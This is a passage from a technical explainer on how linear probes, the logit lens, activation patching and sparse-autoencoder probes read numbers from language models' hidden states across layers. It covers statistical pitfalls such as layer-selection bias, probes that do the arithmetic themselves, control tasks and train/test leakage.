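A linear probe may fail to read a number at layer 5, read it almost perfectly at layer 15 and do worse again at layer 30. In the simplest account of how Gemma 2 2B answers "327+471=", the model first assembles 327 from three digit tokens. Attention then moves 327 to the equals sign, where the model combines it with 471, and the last layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token, "7". Real models may overlap or skip some of these steps, but each step changes what the hidden state contains, so a score from one layer doesn't describe the whole model.

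### Assembling the number

The first step can take many layers when a number is in scientific notation. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) gave seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580?". At every layer, they fitted ridge probes to predict the logarithm of each number from the hidden state at its last token. The probes became accurate only after several layers, and for scientific notation the best layer was near the end of the model. The exponent comes last and immediately gives the number's rough size, but the model has to bring in the 5.7 from earlier tokens.

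Yuchi and colleagues also fitted classifiers at the end of the prompt to read which of the two numbers is larger. These became accurate only in even later layers, exceeding 95% in the higher ones. But when the models had to write the answer, they were right only 50% to 70% of the time. The researchers suspect that accurate magnitudes appear in layers too late for the model to use them well. Consistent with this, models on which probes of the first three layers were more accurate also gave more correct answers, although probes at that depth were still poor. With only seven models, the correlation could have other causes.

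### Why a readable number fades

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, found one quantity that becomes easier to read with depth and another that becomes harder. They gave the model sequences of 29 numbers in which the steps between numbers repeat but the numbers don't. One sequence contains 403, 405, 400 and, much later, 436, 438, 433. To continue it, the model has to find the matching step in the first half and add it to the last number. Its predictions were off by 4.3 on average. The steps range from 1 to 9 in either direction, so repeating the last number would be off by about 5, which is only a little worse.

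The researchers fitted linear probes at two tokens. They probed for the required step, the difference between two consecutive numbers, at the number in the first half of the sequence where that step ends. R² rose above 0.8 after layer 7 and stayed fairly stable up to layer 16. They probed for the last number of the sequence at that number's own token, where R² declined after layer 8. The results differ partly because Llama 3.1 has a single token for each number up to 999, so a number's value is available from the first layer. The step also depends on an earlier token, so it can be computed only after attention has moved information from that token.

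It is less obvious why a number should become harder to read, since each layer adds to the residual stream and doesn't overwrite it. But the additions can get in a probe's way. If layer $\ell$ adds $u_\ell$ to the hidden state, a probe with weights $w$ reads

$$w \cdot h_{\ell+1} = w \cdot h_\ell + w \cdot u_\ell$$

Suppose the first term follows the number perfectly and has a variance of 1, and each further layer adds unrelated variation with a variance of 0.05. After ten further layers, the best R² along this direction is 1/1.5, or 0.67. A refitted probe can do better only if the number is also readable along a direction with less unrelated variation. A layer can also cancel the number directly by adding its negative.

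Some of the decline may come from the probes themselves. Chowdhury and colleagues used least squares without a penalty, with 4,500 training examples for 4,096 coordinates. With normally distributed inputs, a fit this tight multiplies the unexplained variance on new data by about eleven:

$$\frac{n-2}{n-p-2} = \frac{4498}{402} \approx 11$$

If the best possible linear probe had an R² of 0.99 at one layer and 0.95 at another, the fitted probes would score about 0.89 and 0.44, making a modest loss of information look like a large one. Fitting the probes with a ridge penalty, or on several times as many examples, would show how much information about the number is really lost.

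As a control, the researchers tried to read the difference from the hidden state at the last number. R² was negative at every layer, so the model had evidently not copied the difference there in a form that a linear probe could use. Their activation patching suggests that the model uses the difference at the final comma, where it makes its prediction, only from about layer 15. The difference becomes readable at its own token about eight layers earlier.

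### Carries, digits and the next token

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) gives the most detailed layer profile for ordinary addition. Yan gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, prompts of the form "Calculate: 66+75 = ". Yan fitted linear classifiers to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so the results are accuracies rather than R². Yan also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output weights to an earlier hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. The logit lens amounts to a set of linear probes with fixed weights, one for each token in the vocabulary.

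| What the probe reads | Examples | Chance | Where it becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the larger operand comes first, second or neither | About 10,000 | 33% | Highest at layers 10–14 |
| Whether one column produces a carry | 1,000 | 50% | Rises from layer 14, near its maximum by 19 |
| Which of ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509 | 4,000 | 10% | Rises sharply at layers 16–19 |
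| One digit of a three-digit sum | 1,000 | 10% | High and stable only after about layer 28 |
| The next token, by the logit lens | None | – | First ranked top at layers 23–32, most often 29 |

Yan reads this as a sequence of four stages: the structure of the problem, carries and sums, digits, and output. But the gap between sums and digits is doubtful. To tell 500 from 509, a probe needs only the last digit, because every sum in the group has the same first two. So the last digit was readable by layer 19 in one experiment but only after layer 28 in another. The first experiment had four times as many examples, and its sums were all close together. Either difference could have made the digit readable at an earlier layer without any change in the model.

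Accuracy for some quantities peaked and then fell. The classifier for a carry in the hundreds column did best around layer 19 or 20, then got worse, and recovered slightly near the end. A digit classifier trained on additions also worked on subtractions, with up to about 90% accuracy, and on multiplications, with up to about 80%. Yan suggests that the three operations share a representation of numbers. In the late layers, though, the classifier may simply be detecting the token the model is about to output, since the token for 500 is the same whichever operation produced it.

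The order was broadly similar in three other models, but the layer numbers differed. In Qwen2.5-Math 7B, for instance, the correct token first became the logit lens's top prediction at the same layer for all 1,000 additions, while in Llama the layer where this happened was spread over ten layers.

In Qwen3 4B, the digits become readable much more suddenly. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had this 36-layer model add three ten-digit numbers and fitted probes at each step as it wrote the answer. The accuracy of linear probes for the next digit was close to chance up to layer 23 and rose above 80% at around layer 24. The logit lens showed the digit only from layer 30. Up to layer 23, the hidden states clustered by the digit the model had just written, and these clusters disappeared at layer 24.

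Wen and colleagues also probed the attention and MLP outputs separately, this time with small neural networks. Information about the carry appeared in sharp steps in the attention outputs, and the MLP outputs mostly followed. This makes sense because a carry depends on digits further to the right, which attention has to bring in from other tokens.

### A profile that never rises

The result digits may not be readable at any layer if the probe is applied at the wrong token position. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, asked Olmo 3 7B to add numbers of two, four or six digits, reasoning step by step before answering. Dalton used linear classifiers to read each digit of the result at the last token of the prompt and again two-thirds of the way through the reasoning. Averaged over the layers, their accuracy was 19% to 23%, below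 the 25% expected from always guessing the most common digit.

At those points the model is about to write a line of reasoning, which may not require the result yet, whereas in Yan's experiment the answer was the next thing to write. The probes also had few training examples. Dalton compared an early and a late stage of the training that turns Olmo into an assistant, using 192 training problems for the early stage and 125 for the late one. Only six-digit problems reach the highest columns, and there were just 17 of those for the later model. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the digits were missing.

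Classifiers for the carry into a column did better. At the end of the prompt, they were right 71% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 57%, and their accuracy barely changed across the 32 layers. If they were detecting a calculation, accuracy should rise at the layers that perform it. The nearly constant accuracy suggests that they relied on something available from the start, perhaps that large digits tend to produce carries.

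Whether such a quantity counts as readable depends on the test. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested only whether the average hidden states for a quantity's values differ more than chance would allow. They used hidden states at the equals sign in two-digit additions and multiplications, at five depths in each of three models. Of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity, 89% passed. A carry can pass such a test whether a probe gets it right 72% or 99% of the time, so the test puts the first readable layer much earlier than a test of accuracy would.

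### When is the answer finished?

An online exchange between two researchers compares a probe, the logit lens and activation patching on multiplication in Qwen 2.5 7B. The model has 28 layers and writes its answers one digit at a time. One of the researchers fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict the model's next digit. At layer 20, the probe was right 50.8% of the time and had the digit among its top three guesses 90% of the time.

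The other researcher averaged the hidden states from problems with a given answer, such as 168, and put these averages into runs on other problems, at the equals sign and at the digits of the answer. At layer 20, this rarely made the model write 168. The effect grew from layer 22 and was complete by layer 24, where the logit lens had barely begun to show the answer.

These methods give different layers because they measure different things. The patch doesn't change the hidden states at the operands. If the model still needs information from them after layer 20, that information will push the answer back towards the original one. By layer 24, everything that determines the answer has reached the patched positions. The logit lens gives a later layer because the hidden state can contain the complete answer in directions that the output weights don't yet pick up. Wen and colleagues give the same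 explanation for the six-layer gap in Qwen3 4B.

The probe can also give an answer before the model has calculated one. It was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20, but the model seems unlikely to have done much multiplying by layer 5. Attention may simply have carried some of the operands' digits to the probed position. In 7 × 24, one operand is even, so the product's last digit must be even too, which leaves five candidates for that digit before any calculation. A probe could learn regularities like this one by itself, but it doesn't always do so. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan's probes for the sum failed at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B.

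### An SAE belongs to one layer

Researchers can fit a raw probe at any layer, but an SAE probe needs an SAE trained for that layer. Even Gemma Scope covers only some layers of the 27B model. If a sum is easiest to read at a layer without an SAE, researchers have to fit the SAE probe at a different layer.

SAEs for different layers also differ in quality, partly because the hidden states do. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured hidden states in the Pythia family of small models and found that they get longer on average with depth. Suppose a later layer's hidden states are $c$ times as long and an SAE's loss charges $\alpha$ for each active feature, of which there are $N$. The loss is then

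$$\lVert c\,h - c\,\hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha N = c^2\left(\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha}{c^2}\, N\right)$$

When the states are twice as long, the same $\alpha$ is only a quarter as strict, so the SAE will tend to use more features. Designers can prevent this by rescaling the hidden states first, as Lawson and colleagues did. But rescaling doesn't make every layer equally easy to reconstruct, so the figures given earlier for the layer 12 SAE can't be assumed to hold for layer 20.

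A number's share of the variance can also change with depth. If the model writes a sum into the residual stream at a fixed size and the hidden states then double in length, the sum's share of their squared length falls to a quarter of what it was. A raw probe might still read the sum perfectly, but representing it would reduce an SAE's reconstruction error by less. In the last layers, the digit the model is about to output may take up a larger share again. The best layer for an SAE probe could therefore differ from the best layer for a raw probe, even on the same prompts.

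Features also do not carry over from one layer to the next. Feature 5,000 at layer 12 has no particular connection with feature 5,000 at layer 13. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) points out that the order of the features is arbitrary even for two SAEs trained on the same layer. Researchers therefore have to match features by the similarity of their directions, and some features have no match.

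Between neighbouring layers, one way to look for a match is to multiply the decoder of the first SAE by the encoder of the second:

$$M = W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell+1)}\, W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}$$

The entry $M_{ji}$ is the amount by which one unit of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ would raise the input to feature $j$ at layer $\ell+1$ if the layer in between passed that direction through unchanged. When one entry in column $i$ is much larger than the rest, feature $i$ has a clear successor at layer $\ell+1$. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses this matrix to evaluate SAEs trained so that the features at one layer predict those at the next. The paper notes that this training favours good scores on the measure.

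As another solution, Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on all the layers at once, so that feature 5,000, for example, has the same direction at every layer. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, but for any one token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. If features for sums behaved like this, a probe on a few of them at one fixed layer would miss the sum on some prompts. On Gemma 2 2B, the shared SAE's reconstructions, with 32 active features, also raised the loss on next-token prediction by 1.48, compared with 0.11 for the layer 12 SAE, which has about 80 active features.

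An SAE probe needs a new selection of features and new weights at every layer. If its R² drops from layer 12 to layer 13, the model may have changed how it represents the number, or the layer 13 SAE may be worse at preserving it. Training a raw probe at both layers would help to tell these apart, because a change in the model's representation could also lower the raw probe's R², while a worse SAE would not affect it.

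### The best of 26 layers

Comparing an SAE probe at one layer with the best raw probe from any layer mixes the effect of the SAE with the effect of the layer. Suppose that at layer 12 an SAE probe has an R² of 0.88 and a raw probe 0.90, while at layer 17, which has no SAE, a raw probe reaches 0.97. Of the 0.09 gap between the SAE probe and the best raw probe, 0.02 comes from the SAE and 0.07 from the layer. Taking the SAE from the layer where the raw probe does best, as Sinii and Balagansky did in their study of character counts, avoids this mistake but still favours the raw probe a little, because the SAE probe might have done better at another layer.

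Picking the highest score would favour the raw probe even if all layers were equally good. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. Suppose a raw probe has a true R² of 0.90 at each of them, and that the measured values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 26 such errors averages 1.98 standard deviations, so the best observed score averages

$$0.90 + 1.98 \times 0.02 \approx 0.94$$

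An equally good SAE probe measured at only one layer would average 0.90 and appear 0.04 worse. A test set of about 90 additions gives errors of this size. With 1,600 test examples, the standard deviation would be about 0.005, and the apparent gap would shrink to about 0.01.

Real layers don't have independent errors. Lawson and colleagues found that the hidden states at neighbouring layers resemble each other, more so in larger models, and researchers normally test all layers on the same examples. An unusually easy test set will raise every score together, which doesn't help any one layer to stand out. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the bias becomes

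$$1.98 \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the best score averages 0.91 instead of 0.94. That is still about as large as some reported differences between SAE probes and raw probes.

Choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias. Yuchi and colleagues split their questions into 8,000 for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing. They fitted a probe at every layer, picked the one with the highest R² on the validation questions, and reported its result on the test questions. In the example with 26 equal layers, this procedure would give 0.90 on average, because a layer that was lucky on the validation set is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the test set. Dalton avoided the bias by reporting the results for every layer.

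## What can a high R² hide?

Even at a well-chosen layer, R² is easy to misread. For example, if the operands a and b are independent and equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999, a probe for their sum can have an R² of 0.99 while its predictions are typically off by 37. It can also have an R² of exactly 1 when the model hasn't added anything.

### From R² to a typical error

Each operand has a variance of (900² − 1)/12, or about 67,500. The variances of independent numbers add up, so the sum has a variance of 135,000 and a standard deviation of about 367. The errors account for a share 1 − R² of that variance, which gives

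$$\text{typical error} = 367 \times \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

where "typical" means the root mean square.

| R² for the sum | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 116 |
| 0.99 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 12 |
| 0.9999 | 3.7 |
| 0.9999995 | 0.26 |

Only the last of these probes would usually give the right sum after rounding (about 95% of the time, if the errors are normally distributed). A probe that reads only the hundreds digit of each operand has an R² of 0.988. One that gets everything right except the units digit of the sum leaves an error variance of only (10² − 1)/12 = 8.25, so its R² is 1 − 8.25/135,000, or 0.99994, yet it can only guess among ten sums. Papers usually print R² to two decimals, and a probe whose R² rounds to 1.00 can have a typical error of 26. In a comparison of a raw probe with an SAE probe, the typical error at an R² of 0.990 is about three times the error at 0.999, even though the two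 scores look almost equal.

R² also depends on how spread out the test numbers are. If the probe with a typical error of 37 makes errors of the same size on operands from 500 to 599, its R² falls from 0.99 to 0.19, because those sums have a standard deviation of only 41. Clusters raise R². If half the additions use operands from 100 to 199 and the other half use operands from 800 to 899, a probe that only tells the two groups apart, and predicts 299 or 1,699, has an R² of 0.997. Number length had much the same effect on R² for Zhu and colleagues' logarithms. Subtracting each group's mean from the targets and the predictions before computing R² removes the increase due to clustering, for both raw and SAE probes.

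### A probe can do the addition itself

Suppose the model has copied both operands to the equals sign, each along its own direction, and has done nothing else with them:

$$h = h_0 + a\,u + b\,v$$

If u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, a probe with weights w = u + v gives

$$w \cdot (h - h_0) = a + b$$

A linear probe can predict a + b with an R² of 1 from hidden states that encode only a and b separately, because the probe can do the addition itself. This works if a and b are encoded along any two independent directions, even if they aren't perpendicular. Probes could also predict a − b or 3a − 2b perfectly from the same hidden states, so a probe for the difference is a quick check on a probe for the sum.

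Bare additions are especially prone to this problem. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found that when prompts differ only in their numbers, an ordinary linear classifier at the last prompt token reads the units digits of both operands with 96% to 100% accuracy. In varied word problems, the best such classifier read a copied digit correctly at most 52% of the time, even after training on 45,000 questions.

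For a product, a weighted sum of the operands is no longer exact, but it gets surprisingly far. Write a = μ + α and b = μ + β, where μ = 549.5 is the mean. Then

$$ab = \mu^2 + \mu(\alpha + \beta) + \alpha\beta$$

The first two terms are linear in the operands. The last is uncorrelated with both of them. If σ² = 67,500 is the variance of one operand, the linear part has a variance of 2μ²σ² and the remainder has a variance of σ⁴, so the best linear probe on the operands has

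$$R^2 = \frac{2\mu^2}{2\mu^2 + \sigma^2} \approx 0.90$$

The probe's typical error is 67,500, on products that average about 302,000. If the model stores log a and log b, and the probe's target is the logarithm of the product, R² is 1 again, because log ab = log a + log b.

### Targets that copies cannot reach

For the product, the obvious remedy is to regress the target on the operands first and probe for what is left, αβ. Copies of the operands give an R² of 0 on this target, even if the model stores them along curves, because the average of αβ is zero for every value of a and for every value of b. A rougher version rescales the ordinary score, with the operands' own R² as the baseline:

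$$\frac{R^2 - R^2_0}{1 - R^2_0}$$

A probe for the product with an R² of 0.95 accounts for only half of what the operands leave unexplained.

This regression leaves nothing of the sum, so the sum's value can't show whether the model has added, but its units digit can. Whatever a is, the units digit of b is equally likely to be any digit, so the units digit of a + b is too. The same holds with a and b exchanged. A function of a plus a function of b therefore can't correlate with the units digit of the sum, or with that digit's sine and cosine on a circle. If ridge probes for the sine and cosine have a clearly positive R² on new additions, something has combined the operands.

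A classifier is less safe because it can do the addition itself, even if the model hasn't. If the last digits of the two numbers are available separately, the classifier's weighted sums can add them to get a total from 0 to 18, then divide that range into ten intervals, one for each possible last digit of the sum. If each total from 5 to 14 has its own interval, the classifier is right for all of those totals, which make up 75% of all additions.

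Merin therefore measures how accurate a classifier is when given only the operands' digits, and calls this accuracy the copy ceiling. One test used Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs its layers several times, on word problems whose answer is a + b − c. The model never writes a + b. Just before the last digit of the answer, a classifier read the units digit of a + b with an accuracy 21 percentage points above the ceiling.

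Even this shows only that the operands are combined somehow, because a probe can read many combinations from a generic mixture of two numbers. Merin's next test changed the operation, so that a character gives away stickers in one version of a problem and receives them in the other. After copies of the operands and the answer were removed, a + b explained 0.6% of the remaining variance in the addition problems and a − b explained 0.4%. In the subtraction problems, a + b explained 0.1% and a − b explained 0.8%. The hidden state therefore follows the operation, but only faintly, and this result doesn't show whether it holds an intermediate a + b or the finished answer with c added back.

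Kumar and colleagues ran a related check on the shapes, such as rings, that quantities form in hidden states. They removed the directions that belong to related quantities and measured whether the evidence for a shape grew or shrank. It shrank in 81% of 1,330 combinations of model, layer, quantity and preprocessing, including all 217 that concerned answer digits or carries. The check is strict because some related quantities determine the one being tested. In a multiplication, for example, the product of the two units digits determines the units digit of the answer, so removing the product is bound to damage the answer digit.

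For SAE probes, none of these targets is enough by itself. The proof that copies score zero assumes that the probe reads them linearly, but the SAE's encoder is nonlinear. A product can be written as

$$ab = \frac{(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2}{4}$$

If some features each cover a stretch of a + b and others each cover a stretch of a − b, a weighted sum of the features can approximate (a + b)² and (a − b)², and hence the product of a and b. The hidden state may still contain only separate copies of a and b. The simplest check is to fit a linear probe on the raw hidden state at the same layer to αβ, or to the sine and cosine of the units digit. If this probe succeeds, the combination was already in the hidden state. If only the SAE probe succeeds, researchers could build artificial hidden states that lack the combination by adding the average state for each a to the average state for each b and subtracting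 the overall average. If the SAE probe can still recover the product from these states, the encoder must have computed it.

### Fitting noise, and control tasks

With p independent inputs and n training examples, ordinary least squares reaches an average training R² of p/(n − 1) on a target unrelated to the inputs. With 7,200 additions as training examples, that average is 0.32 for 2,304 raw coordinates and 1 for 7,199 active SAE features. The ratio of features to examples can be much higher. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs with up to a million features and at most 1,024 training examples.

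This kind of fitting doesn't raise a held-out R² unless the test data have influenced the choice of features, penalty or layer. Shuffling the targets is a simple way to find such mistakes, because the whole procedure, including feature selection, should then give an R² around zero or below. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports regressions on language-model activations with an R² close to 1 for the real answers and close to 0 for shuffled ones. But shuffling can't expose a probe that adds the operands itself, because such a probe also fails on shuffled sums and so passes the control.

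*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) defines a control task, which is a harder kind of shuffle. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an older language model. In the control version, each word in the vocabulary gets one random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, and by that measure the linear probe is far better, with 26.0 points against 4.5.

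One check for additions would be to assign a random target to each of the 900 possible values of a and keep it the same in every sum. A high R² for this target on new pairs would mean that the probe can memorise operands. This check matters more for SAE probes than for raw probes if the SAE has features for particular numbers, because the probe can then memorise the random targets with one weight per feature.

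Researchers disagree about how to build such controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are little like real language, because the best model for them is one that purely memorises. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which fits linear regressions to the residual stream of two Pythia models, draws the random targets separately for training and test data. Memorising the training targets therefore doesn't improve the test score, so this control detects less than Hewitt and Liang's.

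The way of scoring matters as well. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) defines selectivity for regression as the proportional reduction in squared error relative to the shuffled control:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{real}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{control}}} = 1 - \frac{1 - R^2_{\text{real}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{control}}}$$

If the control probe overfits badly and has an R² of −1, a real probe with an R² of 0 gets a selectivity of 0.5 without predicting anything. SAE probes with thousands of features could easily produce such a control. Reporting both R² values avoids the problem.

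### The same operands in training and test

If a prompt appears in both the training set and the test set, the probe has already been trained on the test answer. Three-digit numbers form 810,000 possible pairs, so with 7,200 random training additions, fewer than 1% of random test pairs are repeats. Operands from 1 to 100 form only 10,000 pairs, so with the same number of training additions, 51% of test pairs are repeats, or 76% if 27 + 41 and 41 + 27 count as the same.

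Removing repeated pairs is not enough if the individual operands recur. Suppose each of the 900 possible first operands and each of the 900 possible second operands has its own random vector of length 2,304, and the hidden state is the sum of the two operands' vectors. These vectors contain no information about size or order. But 1,800 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions are linearly independent, so some set of weights maps each one to its operand's value. A training set of 7,200 additions includes nearly every operand about eight times in each position, which is enough to find those weights. The probe then has an R² of essentially 1 on pairs that were not in the training set.

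Splitting by operand closes this loophole. If 720 of the 900 numbers are for training and 180 are for testing, 64% of all pairs contain only training numbers, 4% contain only test numbers, and the remaining 32% mix the two and can't be used. With random vectors, R² on the test pairs would fall to about zero or below. In a similar control in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), probes on random vectors had a typical error of 293 on unseen numbers from 0 to 999, slightly worse than the 289 from always guessing the mean. Where features respond to single numbers, the split is likely to lower an SAE probe's score more than a raw probe's, because a feature that is never active in training has no fitted weight.

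Studies of yes/no properties show how much overlap between training and test data can inflate a probe's score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) probed for which of two replies people prefer. In an earlier version of the study, each pair of replies had two mirror-image rows, and one could land in the training set and the other in the test set. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 56.5% once both rows had to stay in the same set. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which tests detectors of false statements about scientists, found that the size of the effect depends on the method. When the same scientists could appear in training and test data, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.730 to 0.904 for a neural network probe on Llama, but only from 0.908 to 0.917 for another method.

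### Untrained networks

A linear probe can also get a high R² on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two quantities through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network with random weights. When the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly. A weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth function of the inputs. At the equals sign of an addition, the inputs are just a and b, so a probe on an untrained transformer may also get a high R².

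Kutluozen and colleagues also reverse the regression, predicting the features from the quantities. The quantities accounted for about 20% of the variance in the features in the random network, and 99% in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. But this test also gives a low score when a model accurately stores a number along a curve.

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained 10-layer transformers to give the digit at position D of a number N in base B. A textbook calculation would divide N by B^D, round down and take the remainder after division by B. Linear probes predicted B^D with an R² of 1.00, the quotient N/B^D with 0.96 and the final digit with 0.94. A baseline regression directly on N, B and D reached only 0.25, 0.50 and 0.33 for the same three quantities, so a linear combination of the inputs does not explain the probes' scores.

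Untrained networks with the same architecture explained much more, in some cases nearly as much as the trained ones. Darade and Thorat used the rescaled score above, with the untrained network's R² as the baseline, to measure the share of the remaining gap that training closed. Training closed 98% of the gap for B^D and 89% for the final digit, but at most 33% for the quotient. The quotient's R² of 0.96 is therefore mostly evidence about the architecture and the inputs.

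An SAE probe needs two baselines of this kind, one with an untrained language model and one with an untrained SAE. *SAEBench* (2025) ran the first on yes/no concepts. Probes on raw hidden states reached 94% accuracy with the trained Pythia 1B and 84% with a version that had random weights. Probes on a few SAE features did significantly better when the SAE was trained on the real model than on the random one. Finding readable features doesn't replace this test, because SAEs trained on random transformers often got similar interpretability scores to SAEs trained on real ones (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*).

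The second baseline is similar to the random dictionary described earlier. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and fixed parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. On yes/no probing with few features, these SAEs scored 0.69, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. The version with a fixed encoder is the most useful for reading sums, because an SAE probe uses only the encoder's output, not the decoder.

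### What word associations can predict

Another baseline replaces the language model with much simpler vectors. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had reported that linear probes on Llama 2 predict where places are and when historical figures died, and took this as evidence of a basic model of the world. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on their data with static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it, and no network processes the name. All inputs went through the same kind of ridge probe.

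These are the results for test items that also have a vector for the particular place or person, taken from a model of Wikipedia articles and their links:

| Input to the ridge probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static vector for the place or person | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
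| Pythia 2.8B hidden states | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B hidden states | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The static vectors for places match Pythia's R², although their median error is twice as large. R² is calculated from squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can outweigh many good ones.

Both datasets also have strong clusters. Predicting each place's position as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Using only the century of a death gives 1.00 after rounding. Most of Llama 2's advantage over averaged word vectors comes from picking the right country or century. Within a century, no input let the probe put people in even roughly the right order.

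Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, but does not claim that language models lack such representations. The comparison gives the static vectors an advantage, because each one already stands for an identified place or person and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

For arithmetic, the closest equivalent is the average of the input embeddings over the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, this average mostly reflects which digits occur, not their places. The total of the six digits alone predicts the sum of two three-digit numbers with an R² of about 0.37. In Llama 3, where each operand is a single token, averaging comes close to adding the operands if the embeddings contain a direction for value. Raw and SAE probes should both have to beat this baseline.

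### Outside the training range

A probe that has found a general code for size should also work on numbers larger than those it was fitted to. In the 2019 study of numbers in embeddings, probes fitted to values from −500 to 500 performed poorly on values up to 2,000 in either direction. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven chat models to count between 3 and 15 items in a list. Ridge probes at the last layer gave the exact count 92% to 98% of the time, compared with about 7% for shuffled counts, but did not extrapolate beyond the range they were fitted to. Barenholtz's probes also failed when an entire continent was missing from the training data, with an R² below zero for every input.

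R² can become very negative when a probe is tested on numbers outside its training range. For example, if the training operands run from 100 to 549 and the test operands from 550 to 999, a probe that predicts the largest training sum, 1,098, for every test sum has an R² of about −6.

This kind of failure means something different for each probe. A raw probe fails if the model's encoding bends or changes outside the training range. An SAE probe can fail even if the encoding stays regular. If each feature covers one range of sums, the features for sums above 1,098 are never active in the probe's training data, and ridge regression gives them zero weight. When only those features are active, the probe predicts the same constant for every sum. The same problem occurs when the test sums come from a gap in the middle of the training data, if the gap is wider than the range a feature covers.

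## Does the model use the number that the probe finds?

A probe can pass every control described so far and still read a number that the model does not use. Each layer reads the residual stream through its own fixed weights. If none of those weights respond to the direction that holds a sum, the sum can stay in the residual stream up to the last layer without affecting any output, and the probe's R² would be the same as if the model used the sum.

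### Four claims and four tests

People who say that a model "represents" 798 at the equals sign of "327+471=" may mean any of four things:

| Claim | Test | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The number can be read | Fit a probe and score it on held-out additions | Whether any later layer reads the number |
| Changing it changes the output | Ablate it or steer it | Which route the effect takes, and whether the model ever makes such a change itself |
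| The computation passes through it | Patch it along one route | Whether other routes carry it too |
| The model can state it | Ask the model | Which hidden states the answer came from |

The second and third tests are interventions, which change activations while the model runs. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, such as a probe's weights divided by their length. Let $\bar{h}$ be the average hidden state and $h_{\text{other}}$ the hidden state from a run on another prompt. Then

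$$\text{ablation:}\quad h' = h - \left(v \cdot (h - \bar{h})\right) v$$

$$\text{steering:}\quad h' = h + \alpha v$$

$$\text{patching:}\quad h' = h + \left(v \cdot (h_{\text{other}} - h)\right) v$$

Ablation sets the component along $v$ to its average, which should make the answer worse if the model depends on the number. Steering moves the hidden state a chosen distance $\alpha$ along $v$. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists a probe's weight vector among the directions people use for steering, so steering can also test a probe. Patching copies the component from the other run, which allows the most precise prediction. If the other prompt is "527+471=", the answer should change from 798 to 998.

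All three interventions change a hidden state that many later components use. To test one route, researchers leave the hidden state unchanged and replace only what one token position receives from another through attention.

None of the four claims guarantees the others. For example, OLMo 2 32B adds almost without error, although a wave probe reads its numbers badly. Gemma 2 2B can write a wrong digit even when its hidden state contains information about the right one.

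Kumar and colleagues applied a similar set of four tests to two-digit arithmetic. They asked whether a quantity's values can be told apart, whether the hidden states form a recognisable shape, whether the shape belongs to that quantity or to a related one, and whether ablating the shape changes the score of the correct answer. Only 46 of 1,330 combinations of model, layer, quantity and preprocessing passed all four, though the thresholds were strict. Shapes that belonged to the quantity affected the output no more often than shapes from a related quantity (41% against 42%).

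### A quotient that never reaches the output

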